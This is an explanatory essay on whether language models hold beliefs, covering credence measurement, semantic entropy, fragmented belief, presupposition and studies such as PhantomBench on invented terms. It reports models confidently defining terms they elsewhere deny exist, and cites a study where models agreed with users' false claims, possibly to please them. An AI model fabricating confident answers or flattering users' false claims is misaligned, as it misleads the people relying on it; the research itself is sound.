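When asked for a definition, Gemini often defines a term even though it denies in other answers that the term exists. This fits both the view that the model has a stable belief and the view that its beliefs vary with context. Hu and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioural and don't claim to have observed the mechanism.

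People are also more likely to treat the separate answers as the model's real view when those answers are true. In 16 cases Claude got both facts wrong and still chose the right scientist, and few people would say that it secretly believed the two false answers.

### What the view predicts

If a model has one stable belief behind its changing answers, some measurement of that belief inside the model should stay the same when the answers flip. Better ways of asking should also produce one consistent answer.

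There is some evidence against the first prediction. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of 16 models just before each answer. They asked each question in its original form and again with the wording, format, context or language changed. After removing the shifts in activations common to all the questions, they compared the remaining shift with the typical distance between the activations for two different facts of the same kind. Their scores imply that the average remaining shift for factual questions was larger than that distance in nine of the 16 models.

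Qwen2.5-7B also made more errors when its activations were less stable. Among questions it had first answered correctly, its accuracy on the changed versions was 83.8% when the activations were relatively stable and 66.3% when they were not. But activations also reflect features such as a question's language and format, so they can change a lot while the model's verdict stays the same. A fair test would need to measure the verdict alone, as truth probes and a related method called contrast-consistent search try to do.

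The second prediction has somewhat more support. Giving Claude more time to reason cut its errors in the scientist study from 23.9% to 6.2%, although Gemini's rose slightly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of a set of facts when given the Wikipedia text that led up to them. When asked in other ways, they couldn't reliably recall 25–33% of the facts without reasoning. Across the models studied, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems hidden may often be stored like this and recoverable with the right prompt.

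However, reasoning can also produce a verdict that wasn't there before. A model might reason that it doesn't recognise "pericline circuit", that the two words don't fit together, and that someone has probably invented the term. If it reaches this conclusion every time, it can work out the answer reliably, but that doesn't show that it already held this verdict when it gave definitions without reasoning.

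### Information and belief

The weak step in the argument for a hidden belief is inferring that a model believed the right answer all along because it can give that answer. A correct answer under some conditions shows only that the model can access the information. A historian of astrology can correctly say what astrologers expect when Mercury is in retrograde without believing it.

The problem is especially clear for existence questions. If any answer that a prompt can bring out counts as a belief, then a model that answers yes to one prompt and no to another believes both. To choose between the answers, someone has to know which is right, but knowing whether a circuit or disease exists doesn't show which answer the model takes to be true.

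Probes have the same problem, because researchers usually train them on examples labelled with the truth. A probe can learn to combine pieces of information that the model never combines. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a simple linear model trained on the activations for a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's text did, particularly for less common statistics. This shows that the activations contained useful information, but the language model may never have formed the better estimate.

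*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between whether a model refuses a question or makes up an answer and whether its answer is correct. The first depends on the model, so its activations must carry some trace of it. They need not represent correctness, which also depends on the world. In the small models tested, adding activations improved predictions of correctness by about three percentage points or less over predictions from the prompt alone.

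Researchers can get better evidence of belief by testing whether the model uses the information. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) reports such a test for questions like which continent Kenya is in. Deleting the internal pattern for "Africa" late in the model's processing affected the answer more than random changes did. Altering the pattern also affected "Africa" and "African" in matching ways, though this didn't carry over in the same way to arbitrary code words. So the answer depended on the information, not just on one particular word.

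When a model's answers conflict, showing that one of them depends on information inside the model isn't enough to identify a belief, because wrong answers depend on such information too. When Gemini explains what a pericline circuit is, it uses something it has learned about circuits. Showing that the explanation depends on that information wouldn't prove that Gemini believes the term is real.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that if a model that only talks asserts two contradictory things, it isn't obvious what evidence we should use to decide which one it believes. The paper suggests studying models that can also take actions. If a model says that a reference is fake and then removes it from a bibliography, the removal is better evidence that it believed the reference was fake than repeating the statement would be.

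## The view that models hold graded or divided beliefs

A model may say "yes" in 70 of 100 sessions and "no" in the other 30 because it is unsure whether the thing exists. On this view, it has a credence of about 0.7, like a person who is 70% sure that a shop is open, and each answer is a random draw from that single state. On another view, the model has two conflicting beliefs, which it holds in different settings, like a person who takes the shop to be open when planning errands and closed when giving directions.

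### From a credence to an answer

A credence of 0.7 explains why a model says yes 70% of the time only if the model's probability for the word "Yes" matches its credence. Sampling would then produce yes at about that rate. But a person who is 70% sure that a festival exists will probably say "I think so" every time, rather than say no three times out of ten.

Training on text gives some reason to expect a match. The model receives a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that "Yes" follows a certain question in a share *q* of texts, and "No" follows it in the rest. The average penalty is

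−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. So a model that has learned from texts that say yes 70% of the time should give "Yes" a probability of 0.7. But *q* measures what people write, and for something like the seahorse emoji it could be high even though the thing doesn't exist.

Later training can also stop the frequency of a model's yes answers from matching its credence. Suppose developers give 1 point for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, and that 70% of the things the model is 70% sure about turn out to exist. Saying yes 70% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average, while always saying yes earns 0.7. This training pushes the model towards always saying yes, even if it learns nothing new about whether these things exist. A model with a credence of 0.7 could therefore give the same answer in all 100 sessions.

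### Three measurements that can disagree

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three ways researchers try to measure a model's credence. They can ask a question many times and count the answers, look up the probability the model gives to the token "Yes", or ask the model how confident it is. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, the count suggests a credence of 0.95. If it then says it is 75% confident, the two measurements differ.

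For a one-word answer, the count and the token probability should agree if the program samples from the model's probabilities without changing them. Many programs do change them, for example by adjusting the temperature or using top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold and discards the rest. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 and the threshold is 0.6, only "Yes" is kept, and the model answers yes in all 100 sessions. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and discarding no tokens.

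The count and the token probability also differ when the model reasons before answering. The chance of a yes is then

*P*(yes) = Σ *P*(*r*) × *P*(yes | *r*),

where the sum covers every line of reasoning *r* that the model might write. If 70% of the reasoning concludes that the thing exists and 30% that it doesn't, about 70 sessions in 100 will say yes. But once the model has written its conclusion, the probability of "Yes" will be close to either 1 or 0. Anyone who looked at that number in a single session would think the model was certain.

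Stated confidence has its own problems. The model samples the number it reports, so it might say 75% in one session and 90% in the next. Averaging over many sessions would remove that noise, but the average could still be an imitation of how a careful person talks. Keeling and Street cite a warning by Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. (Calibrated means that about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% confidence are true, and likewise for other percentages.)

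Measuring a model's internal activations might avoid some of this. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models false statements such as "The capital of France is New York" and then asked for the capital. While the model reasoned, they copied its activations into a second run of the same model and had that run describe what the activations contained. Their score is the share of descriptions that named the true answer minus the share that named the false one.

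For Gemma 3 27B, the median score was 0.45 when the prompt contained no false statement. It fell to −0.22 when the prompt attributed the statement to an anonymous Reddit post, and to −0.40 when it attributed it to a reliable source such as an encyclopedia. A credence should respond to testimony in this way. However, the score also fell to 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the false answer without asserting it. For example, "New York is a city" is not evidence about the capital of France. So the score partly measures which words appear in the prompt. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation that guides the response, whether or not the model takes it to be true.

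### Semantic entropy

Counting is harder when a model answers in full sentences, because two differently worded answers may mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by sampling several answers and having another language model check which of them imply each other. Answers that imply each other go into one group. The semantic entropy is then

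SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*),

where the sum covers the groups and *P*(*c*) is the probability of an answer in group *c*. In the simplest version, *P*(*c*) is just the share of the sampled answers that fall in the group.

Suppose that seven of ten answers state, in various words, that a pericline circuit exists, and three state that it doesn't. The semantic entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61. It would be 0.69, the highest value for two groups, if the answers were evenly split, and 0 if all ten agreed.

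Farquhar and colleagues tested whether high entropy predicts wrong answers, using ten samples per question and older models such as Llama 2. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the wrong one had higher entropy about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When entropy was computed over exact wordings, the figure was 69%. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) later matched earlier performance with 41% fewer samples on average.

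The entropy score can be misleadingly low for existence questions. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, so that the score runs from 0 to 1. With ten samples, an even split between yes and no scores only 0.30, because a score of 1 requires ten different answers. A warning threshold chosen for open-ended questions could therefore miss a model answering yes or no at random.

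A mistake that the model makes every time has an entropy of 0, and Farquhar and colleagues deliberately exclude such errors. They are looking for what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change for irrelevant reasons. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation and sometimes a similar one.

High entropy also doesn't show that the model has a credence. Farquhar and colleagues treat scattered answers as a sign of uncertainty, while *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief. An entropy of 0.61 is consistent with both interpretations. It is a useful warning under either one, so engineers who only want to catch errors don't need to choose between them.

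### Doubts about model credences

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean it literally. They think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. A probe can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but it could also do this if the activations encoded desires that happened to line up with the truth. And even a state that does represent truth need not come in degrees, as credences do.

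They also doubt that the usual measurements would find the credences if they existed. A token probability belongs to a word, whereas a credence belongs to a claim, so researchers need a rule that connects the two. The obvious rule is that the credence equals the probability of "Yes". But the model might also agree by saying "sure" or "absolutely", so the rule should add those up. The model will also give a little probability to irrelevant words such as "triangle", so the words for yes and no won't add up to 1. To correct for this, one can divide:

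credence = *P*(yes words) / [*P*(yes words) + *P*(no words)].

This leaves out "probably" and "perhaps", which do express an attitude to the claim. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, there is no obvious way to combine them into a single credence.

An experimenter could reduce that problem by telling the model to answer only yes or no. The harder problem is that equivalent wordings give different probabilities. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" ask the same thing, and choosing one as the measure of the real credence would be arbitrary. Villuri and colleagues found that rewording changes the ranking relatively little, so the weaker position that a model could be more confident of one thing than of another without having an exact credence in either might survive this objection.

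Hofweber, Hase and colleagues are more optimistic in *Are language models rational?* (2024). They propose an account of credence for language models and ask whether the coherence norms for strength of belief apply to these models. Coherence is worth checking because a number that breaks the rules of probability is a poor candidate for a degree of belief, however one measures it.

### Beliefs that depend on the setting

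The idea of divided belief is older than language models. In *Logic for Equivocators*, the philosopher David Lewis recalled once thinking that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but Lewis never believed all three together, because his beliefs were in overlapping fragments that came into use in different situations. One fragment contained the east–west belief, another contained the north–south belief, and both contained the belief that the street and the railroad were parallel. When he noticed the conflict, he concluded that both ran northeast–southwest.

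In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) compares the beliefs of a person with divided beliefs to an atlas. A traveller uses one map at a time, and the maps may conflict. Egan represents each fragment as a credence function paired with the situations in which it guides behaviour. So a divided believer need not be certain of anything. In one setting, a model could have a credence of 0.1 that a term is real, and in another, a credence of 0.9.

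One of Egan's cases resembles the errors that Hu and colleagues found, in which Claude knew two facts about a pair of scientists but didn't use them to tell the scientists apart. During a thunderstorm, the power fails and the television goes dark. The person watching decides to go upstairs and check email on the computer, which has no power either. This person clearly knows that computers need electricity, but didn't use that knowledge when making the plan.

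Another of Egan's examples is a strong chess player who gives his friends terrible advice while playing well himself. Two fragments of his beliefs guide him at the same time, so identifying a setting requires specifying the task as well as the date or session. Gemini could likewise use one fragment to answer whether a pericline circuit exists and another to explain what one is.

Lewis kept his new belief once he had noticed the conflict, but a language model may settle a conflict in one conversation and still start the next with the same division. This might be why a user can correct a chatbot about a made-up disease and see the same mistake the next day.

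### Partial belief and predictable behaviour

Some philosophers would avoid saying that a divided model has two beliefs. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) argues that to believe something is to fit a stereotype, a cluster of tendencies that people associate with the belief. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge tends to say so, look there when thirsty, conclude that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if the fridge is empty. On this view, a person who has only some of these tendencies is in between believing and not believing, and there is no further fact about whether they really believe it.

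This is different from having a credence of 0.5, which would make a person consistently hesitant and perhaps willing to bet at even odds. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but tend to act as if they thought otherwise. These people may never hesitate. A model that firmly denies that a term exists and then confidently explains it is more like them than like someone who is unsure.

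However, not every departure from the stereotype counts. A stingy man who knows he has beer may not offer any to his guests, but he still fully believes it is there. Schwitzgebel says we excuse a departure when it is confined to a narrow range of circumstances and doesn't suggest broader departures. If Gemini treats a pericline circuit as real only when someone asks for a definition, it may just be playing along, and we could still say it disbelieves in such circuits. If it also puts them into shopping lists and repair plans, it is in between believing and disbelieving.

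Fully matching Schwitzgebel's stereotype also requires conscious experiences such as surprise, which language models may not have. On Daniel Dennett's account, which doesn't require such experiences, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adopts this standard but points out that it is hard to apply to chatbots because we don't know what, if anything, they want. We can usually work out what an animal believes from what it does because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. Gemini's definition of a pericline circuit suggests that it believes the thing is real if it aims at accuracy, but is compatible with disbelief if it aims to please the person asking.

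### Beliefs of a character

A related proposal is that the beliefs belong to the character the model is playing. A more recent version gives one character a special place, unlike Shanahan and colleagues' role-play account. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) summarises this version as the view that training on text teaches a model a range of characters, and further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which has its own goals, beliefs and values. The paper itself describes a character as a set of the model's beliefs that a context makes more prominent, on top of a broader view of the world. It uses "belief" only for whatever helps to predict behaviour, and allows that these may be what the philosopher David Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs, which function in some ways like beliefs without necessarily being real ones.

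Researchers gave eight models two questionnaires about what the world is like. Each model's answers varied little when it took the questionnaires again. Adding a single sentence such as "You are a philosopher" or "You are a tax accountant" barely changed the answers about whether the world is good or safe. It had more effect on the other questionnaire, where the philosopher's answers moved towards a spiritual view of reality and the accountant's towards accepting hierarchy. So the answers were fairly steady for one character and sometimes different for another, as the proposal predicts. But these are questions of outlook, and a model's answer about whether a battle took place might change much less.

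It can be hard to tell whether a prompt has changed a model's belief or only started a role-play. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes an attempt to distinguish the two. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise without strong evidence or something close to a jailbreak. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. When they used implausible fictional scenarios, "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always brought back its usual identity. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed what it believed about itself.

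The same test could be tried after Gemini has defined an invented term, by telling it to stop playing along and then asking whether the term is real. If Gemini immediately said no, that would suggest it had been pretending. But the follow-up also strongly hints that the term is invented, so Gemini might have only just concluded that it isn't real. A model's identity is also an unusual case, because the model may have little evidence about it beyond the prompt.

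The character proposal doesn't easily explain why Gemini's answers about invented terms differ. The ordinary Assistant seems to be answering in both cases, and only the task has changed. Treating the Assistant as a fact-checker in one case and a tutor in the other would make "character" just another word for "setting". If the Assistant is a single character, either its own beliefs are divided or it is playing along.

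### Patterns that would count against each view

Both views risk fitting any behaviour, because their defenders can give the model a new credence or a new fragment for every prompt. Egan takes this risk seriously and cites Elga and Rayo's warning that listing very specific situations, each with its own beliefs, only redescribes the behaviour. To avoid this, researchers have to say in advance which prompts belong to the same setting and then test new prompts.

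Suppose researchers ask a model about one invented term in three ways, with 100 fresh sessions for each. The numbers below are made up to show what different results would mean.

| "Does it exist?" (yes) | "Is it made up?" (no) | "What does it mean?" (defines it) | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 67 | 72 | One credence near 0.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 97 | Opposite beliefs in two settings |
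| 70 | 20 | 55 | Neither view as stated |

The small differences in the top row are consistent with chance, since a true rate of 70% typically varies by about five answers in 100. In the bottom row, two direct questions about the same fact give incompatible rates, which a single credence can't explain. Any reasonable division would also put both questions in the same setting, and the answers within that setting vary widely. Jung and Gonen's figures of 6% and 42% don't fit this table because they are shares of terms. Gemini might define some terms every time and others never, or define all of them some of the time.

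A defender of credences could object to this reading of the middle row. People rarely ask what a term means unless they have seen it somewhere, so the question is evidence that the term exists. Raising a credence from 0.06 to 0.42 multiplies the odds by about eleven, so the model would have to treat a request for a definition, compared with a direct question, as evidence that favours a real term by about eleven to one. That isn't absurd for everyday questions. But if the objection is right, the gap should nearly disappear when the prompt explains that a computer chose the term from a list without regard to whether it was real. If the gap stayed just as wide, that would count against the view that the model has a single credence.

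Credences also have to be consistent with each other. For example, a model can't be more confident that a pericline circuit is a real kind of amplifier than that it is real at all. If its answer rates often broke this rule, even with wording and sampling held fixed, they would be poor evidence of a degree of belief.

If Gemini's beliefs are divided, and it has one about pericline circuits when it acts as a tutor, its answers in that setting should agree with each other. It should define the circuit in roughly the same way each time, and its claims about how the circuit works should follow from that definition. If the definition changes with every session, Gemini has no such belief to draw on and is making up an answer each time. A fixed definition would be better evidence of divided beliefs, although the model might only be making the same guess from the parts of the name.

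## Whether two phrasings ask the same question

A person can say that unicorns don't exist and then explain that a unicorn is a horse with a horn on its forehead. These answers don't conflict, because one is about animals and the other is about the meaning of a word. Gemini's answers about invented terms might be compatible too. Opposite answers contradict each other only if they answer the same question, so researchers need to check this before asking which belief, if any, the answers reflect.

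### Presupposition and accommodation

The standard account of what a question takes for granted owes much to the philosopher P. F. Strawson. Rumfitt (1998), in *Presupposition*, illustrates Strawson's idea with the sentence "Kepler died in misery", which presupposes that Kepler existed. If he didn't, the sentence is neither true nor false. "Kepler did not die in misery" presupposes this too, so answering no doesn't remove the assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists names and definite descriptions, such as "the Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago", among the expressions that carry presuppositions.

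A direct answer to "Where was the pericline circuit discovered?" cannot deny that the circuit exists. To deny it, the hearer has to object to the question, which people seldom do. If a colleague says she has to collect her sister from the station, a listener who didn't know she had a sister assumes that she has one. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation. When a remark needs a presupposition, hearers normally supply it and the conversation carries on.

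A hearer can go along with a presupposition without believing it. If someone says she has to leave early to meet her sister, a listener might suspect that the sister is an excuse and still say "Give her my regards." Similarly, a model that defines an invented term may have disbelieved throughout that the term is real, or the question may have raised its credence that it is. We can't tell which from the definition alone.

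Some wordings also presuppose more than others. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites a 2024 study of health questions in which stronger presuppositions made models agree more often with users' claims, even false ones. The stronger presuppositions may have raised the models' credence in those claims, but a tendency to please users would produce the same result.

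### Senses of "exist"

When asked whether Hogwarts exists, one person may say no because they are thinking of Scotland, and another may say yes because they are thinking of the novels. They agree about the facts, and adding the missing words, "in the real world" or "in the books", removes the conflict. Bixonimania is similar, since it exists as a hoax but not as a disease.

A word can also have a meaning when the thing it names doesn't exist. Chemists once thought that burning objects released a substance called phlogiston. A model that says phlogiston doesn't exist and then defines the word is right both times.

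Jung and Gonen's wording mostly avoids this problem, which could have ruined the comparison between Gemini's two kinds of answer. Their existence prompts for terms ask about the term itself, as in "Is 'X' a real term?" A term in use has a meaning, so someone who says that a term isn't real and then states its meaning as established fact has contradicted themselves. One of their wordings, "Have you heard of the term 'X'?", is looser because a person can answer no without denying that other people use the term.

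### How Jung and Gonen built PhantomBench

Jung and Gonen needed names that look real but refer to nothing. They started from 17 collections of real names, including medical and legal terms, science glossaries, events and creative works. For terms, they made new words by joining pieces of real ones, such as "entermolecule" from "enteric" and "macromolecule". They then replaced half the words in a real term with these new words, which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events and works, they attached a rare phrase to a common pattern from the same category, such as "Wagner" to "Battle for", which gave "Battle for Wagner".

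This produced 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen searched their collection of 3.4 billion documents for each one, in four styles of capitalisation, and removed the 31,001 that appeared at least once. They then removed some of the names that shared a pattern, which left 62,411 (36,901 terms and 25,510 names of events, works and places).

These names are only unattested, meaning that they don't appear in that collection. The documents stop in 2023, so any name coined later is missing. The discarded candidates also suggest that people have used some of the names with no matches. Of those candidates, 1,895 appeared exactly twice and 3,402 exactly once, so the number of names was rising as the number of appearances fell towards zero.

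Jung and Gonen's web search flagged 4.6% of a sample. They also checked whether the collection contained slightly different forms of the same names, and it did for 6.9% of the sample. Excluding either group changed none of the rates they rechecked by more than 1.7 percentage points.

They also asked two fluent English speakers to rate some of the names. The invented terms scored about as well as rare real terms for plausibility and for sounding specific, although the raters barely agreed about which terms looked plausible. Invented events and works sounded less specific than real ones, averaging 2.64 out of 5 against 3.62. For instance, "Delta Air train crash" could be read as a clumsy description of a real crash. The results for terms are therefore easier to interpret.

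For every name, the prompts asked whether it existed, what it meant, and what date and place went with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, then judged whether each response abstained. Abstaining included doubting the name, asking for context, suggesting the user meant something else, and openly guessing a meaning from the name's parts. Any other response counted as treating the name as real. On 120 sample responses, the judge agreed with four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

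The judging rules count a response as abstaining if it says that a term "is not something that was released at a certain point", even though this assumes the term's existence, just as "Kepler did not die in misery" assumes that Kepler existed. The results therefore probably understate how often models accept the presupposition.

### How the answers changed with the question

On the full set of names, six small open models treated the name as real in 16.2% of answers to questions about its existence and 33.4% of answers to questions about its meaning. All six had a higher rate for meaning than for existence. Without Gemma 3 12B, the averages fall to 10.2% and 22.8%.

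Jung and Gonen tested more models on a subset of 1,060 terms. The table shows how often some of these models treated a term as real.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it emerge? | Where did it start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.32% | 41.60% | 14.06% | 27.08% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.45% | 40.47% | 22.26% | 30.66% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.06% | 54.77% | 55.01% | 72.68% |
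| Gemma 3 12B | 33.30% | 87.26% | 69.25% | 85.28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.34% | 26.42% | 0.94% | 3.58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.91% | 9.06% | 3.87% | 3.21% |

A false presupposition can't be the whole explanation. "When did it first emerge?" assumes that the term is real, as "What does it mean?" does, yet Llama gave a date for fewer than 1% of the terms. It was much more likely to say a term was real when asked directly. Jung and Gonen suggest that the kind of answer matters, since a date has to be specific while many different meanings would sound plausible. A model can also piece together a meaning from the parts of a name, but it can't work out a date that way.

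A model could also believe that a term is real but say that it doesn't know when people began using it, which the judge would count as abstaining. So the rates for dates and places measure how willing a model is to supply details, and a low rate doesn't show that the model thinks the term is invented.

### The minimum number of conflicts

Gemini 3.6 Flash's percentages correspond to 67 terms that it treated as real when asked directly and 441 that it treated as real when asked for a meaning. Jung and Gonen don't report how many terms are in both groups, but even if all 67 are among the 441, Gemini treated 441 − 67 = 374 terms as real when asked for a meaning but not when asked directly. That is the minimum number of conflicts.

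In general, let *a* be the share of terms that a model affirms when asked directly and *m* the share that it treats as real when asked for a meaning. The share that it defines without affirming is at least

*m* − *a* = 41.60% − 6.32% = 35.28%,

and at most *m*, or 41.60%, which would require that no term was in both groups. For GPT-OSS with low reasoning the minimum is about 51%, while for Qwen 3 8B it is only about 4%. Newer versions of Gemini Flash haven't improved on this measure. The minimum was 29.9% for version 2.5, 30.2% for 3.5 and 35.3% for 3.6.

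The calculation doesn't require knowing which of the unattested terms name real things. If the pericline circuit turned out to be a real device, Gemini's definition might be right and its doubts wrong, but the two would still conflict.

Counting two responses as a contradiction assumes that the judge classified them correctly and that both were about the same term. Models sometimes replace a term without saying so. A model asked about "deathinducing excitation" might instead describe the death-inducing signaling complex, which is real. Jung and Gonen had no reliable way to count these cases, but they could count small spelling changes that produced a form found in their documents. Treating all of those as abstentions would lower the overall rate by only 0.45 points on average.

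Not affirming that a term is real is also weaker than denying it. If Gemini answers that it isn't familiar with a term and later defines it, the two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because an unfamiliar term can still be real. But an honest person who was unfamiliar with a term would say that their definition was a guess, and the judge counted open guesses as abstentions. So Gemini defined at least 35.28% of the terms with more confidence than its answer to the direct question warranted. That figure is a minimum for outright contradictions only if every answer that didn't affirm a term denied it.

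Random sampling can't explain the gap. If Gemini had been equally likely to treat a given term as real whichever question it answered, the two totals would rarely have differed by more than about 50 terms, but they differed by 374. This counts against the view that both answers are random draws from one fixed credence, though a defender could say that being asked for a meaning raises the credence. The gap is consistent with the other three readings: Gemini may disbelieve in the terms and play along, have different beliefs in different settings, or only be continuing two kinds of text.

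### Rewordings with the same answer

A fairer comparison would use questions that have the same answer and rest on the same assumptions. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, an early collection of this kind. Its 328 sentence patterns cover 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and its network. A model that completes "*Seinfeld* premiered on ___" with NBC and "*Seinfeld* originally aired on ___" with ABC has contradicted itself.

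Different answers are not always inconsistent. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so if a model names one the first time and the other the second time, both answers are correct. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues measured consistency only for relations with a single right answer. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) describes an improved version of the collection that keeps this restriction.

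The best model tested, which like the others predates today's chatbots, gave matching answers to 61.1% of pairs of phrasings. It was more consistent on facts it got right with at least one wording (65.2%) than on facts it got wrong with every wording (48.1%). This difference is some evidence against the view that models have no beliefs at all. But a rule that always gave the most common answer for each relation would have been perfectly consistent and right only 23.1% of the time.

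Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, changed the prompts even less. On Med-HALT, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, they only shuffled the options, which clearly leaves the question the same. They then measured what they call ambiguity, the share of questions for which at least two versions of the prompt got different answers.

Llama 2 13B Chat was right about 35% of the time in every order, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. However, it changed its answer on 60.5% of the questions. Most of the other models also changed their answers on at least half the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy but changed its answer on only 31%.

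Ganesh and colleagues call this prompt multiplicity, meaning that prompts with similar overall scores produce different answers to individual questions. They suggest that the models may effectively have been guessing on Med-HALT. That is evidence that these old models had no belief, or at most a weak credence, about many of the medical facts. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, most of the errors stayed the same across versions of the prompt. A model that repeats a myth however the prompt is arranged seems more likely to have a stable false belief.

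Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, made larger changes. Their tool, BenchDrift, rewrites a problem in several ways and uses a language model to discard any version with a different correct answer. This left an average of about 20 versions per problem. Eight open models then answered 500 problems from each of three benchmarks at temperature zero. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems as originally written. It solved 99.2% in at least one version, but only 38.2% in every version. Across all the models and benchmarks, the average gap between the share solved in at least one version and the share solved in every version was 74.7 percentage points.

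That gap exaggerates the harm done by a typical rewording, because the worst-case score falls with every version added. If a model had an independent 95% chance of getting each of 20 versions right, it would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. The results for single kinds of rewriting are more informative. Breaking a problem into a string of smaller questions made the models lose 48.9% of their correct answers, while adding blank space made them lose 11.7%. Blank space can't change a problem's meaning, so at least some of the instability does not come from a misunderstanding about the question.

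Thakur and colleagues also recorded the average probability that a model gave to the tokens in its original answer. Rewording made 38.1% of correct answers wrong when that probability was below 0.85, and 18.5% when it was at least 0.95. The credence reading predicts a difference in this direction. However, the average covers every token in a worked solution, so it is a rough measure of confidence in the final answer.

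### Checking that a paraphrase keeps the meaning

In one of Thakur and colleagues' examples, Phi-4 solved a problem about the thickness of four books but said a rewritten version did not give enough information. That reply would be correct if the rewriting had dropped one of the measurements. A language model checked that none was missing, but Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human validation.

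Automatic paraphrasing involves a trade-off between keeping a question's meaning and changing its wording. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several models as paraphrasers, using another model to judge whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. One small model kept it only 65% of the time, while another did so 99% of the time, largely by making near copies. Yu and colleagues then trained their own paraphraser, rewarding it for paraphrases that the judge accepted and that led a second model to a wrong answer. They generated five paraphrases of each question that GPT-5 had first answered correctly. For 12–26% of these questions, at least one paraphrase that the judge accepted led GPT-5 to a wrong answer.

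Those figures don't measure how GPT-5 would respond to ordinary rewordings, because the training favored rewordings that produced wrong answers. The training could also have rewarded rewordings that changed a question's meaning without the judge noticing, since those would produce wrong answers too. Further analyses by Yu and colleagues suggest that such changes don't account for the failures.

In a larger and less adversarial test, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) paraphrased about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks and gave them to 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. The test left out benchmarks with yes/no answers, so its results provide little evidence about existence questions.

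### Changing only the context

Another way to keep the question fixed is to leave its wording alone and put an irrelevant sentence in front of it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, did this with sentences such as "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career", followed by a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They sampled 30 answers with added sentences and 30 without, and calculated

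C3 = 1 − *D*(answers without added context, answers with it),

where *D* is a distance between the two sets of answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. C3 stands for cross-contextual consistency. A score of 1 means that the added sentences made no difference.

Answers with higher C3 scores were more likely to be correct. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, a correct answer had a higher C3 than an incorrect one about 82% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The same comparison gave 79% for agreement between repeated answers to the same prompt, 77% for agreement across paraphrases, and 49% for the models' own stated confidence. C3 was much less useful on high-school statistics questions, at 60%.

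These results make it hard to dismiss every answer as equally empty, because stable answers are somewhat more likely to be true. The results are consistent with models having stable beliefs, or high credences, about well-known facts and something weaker about other facts. But Wu and colleagues also found groups of questions on which models were consistently wrong.

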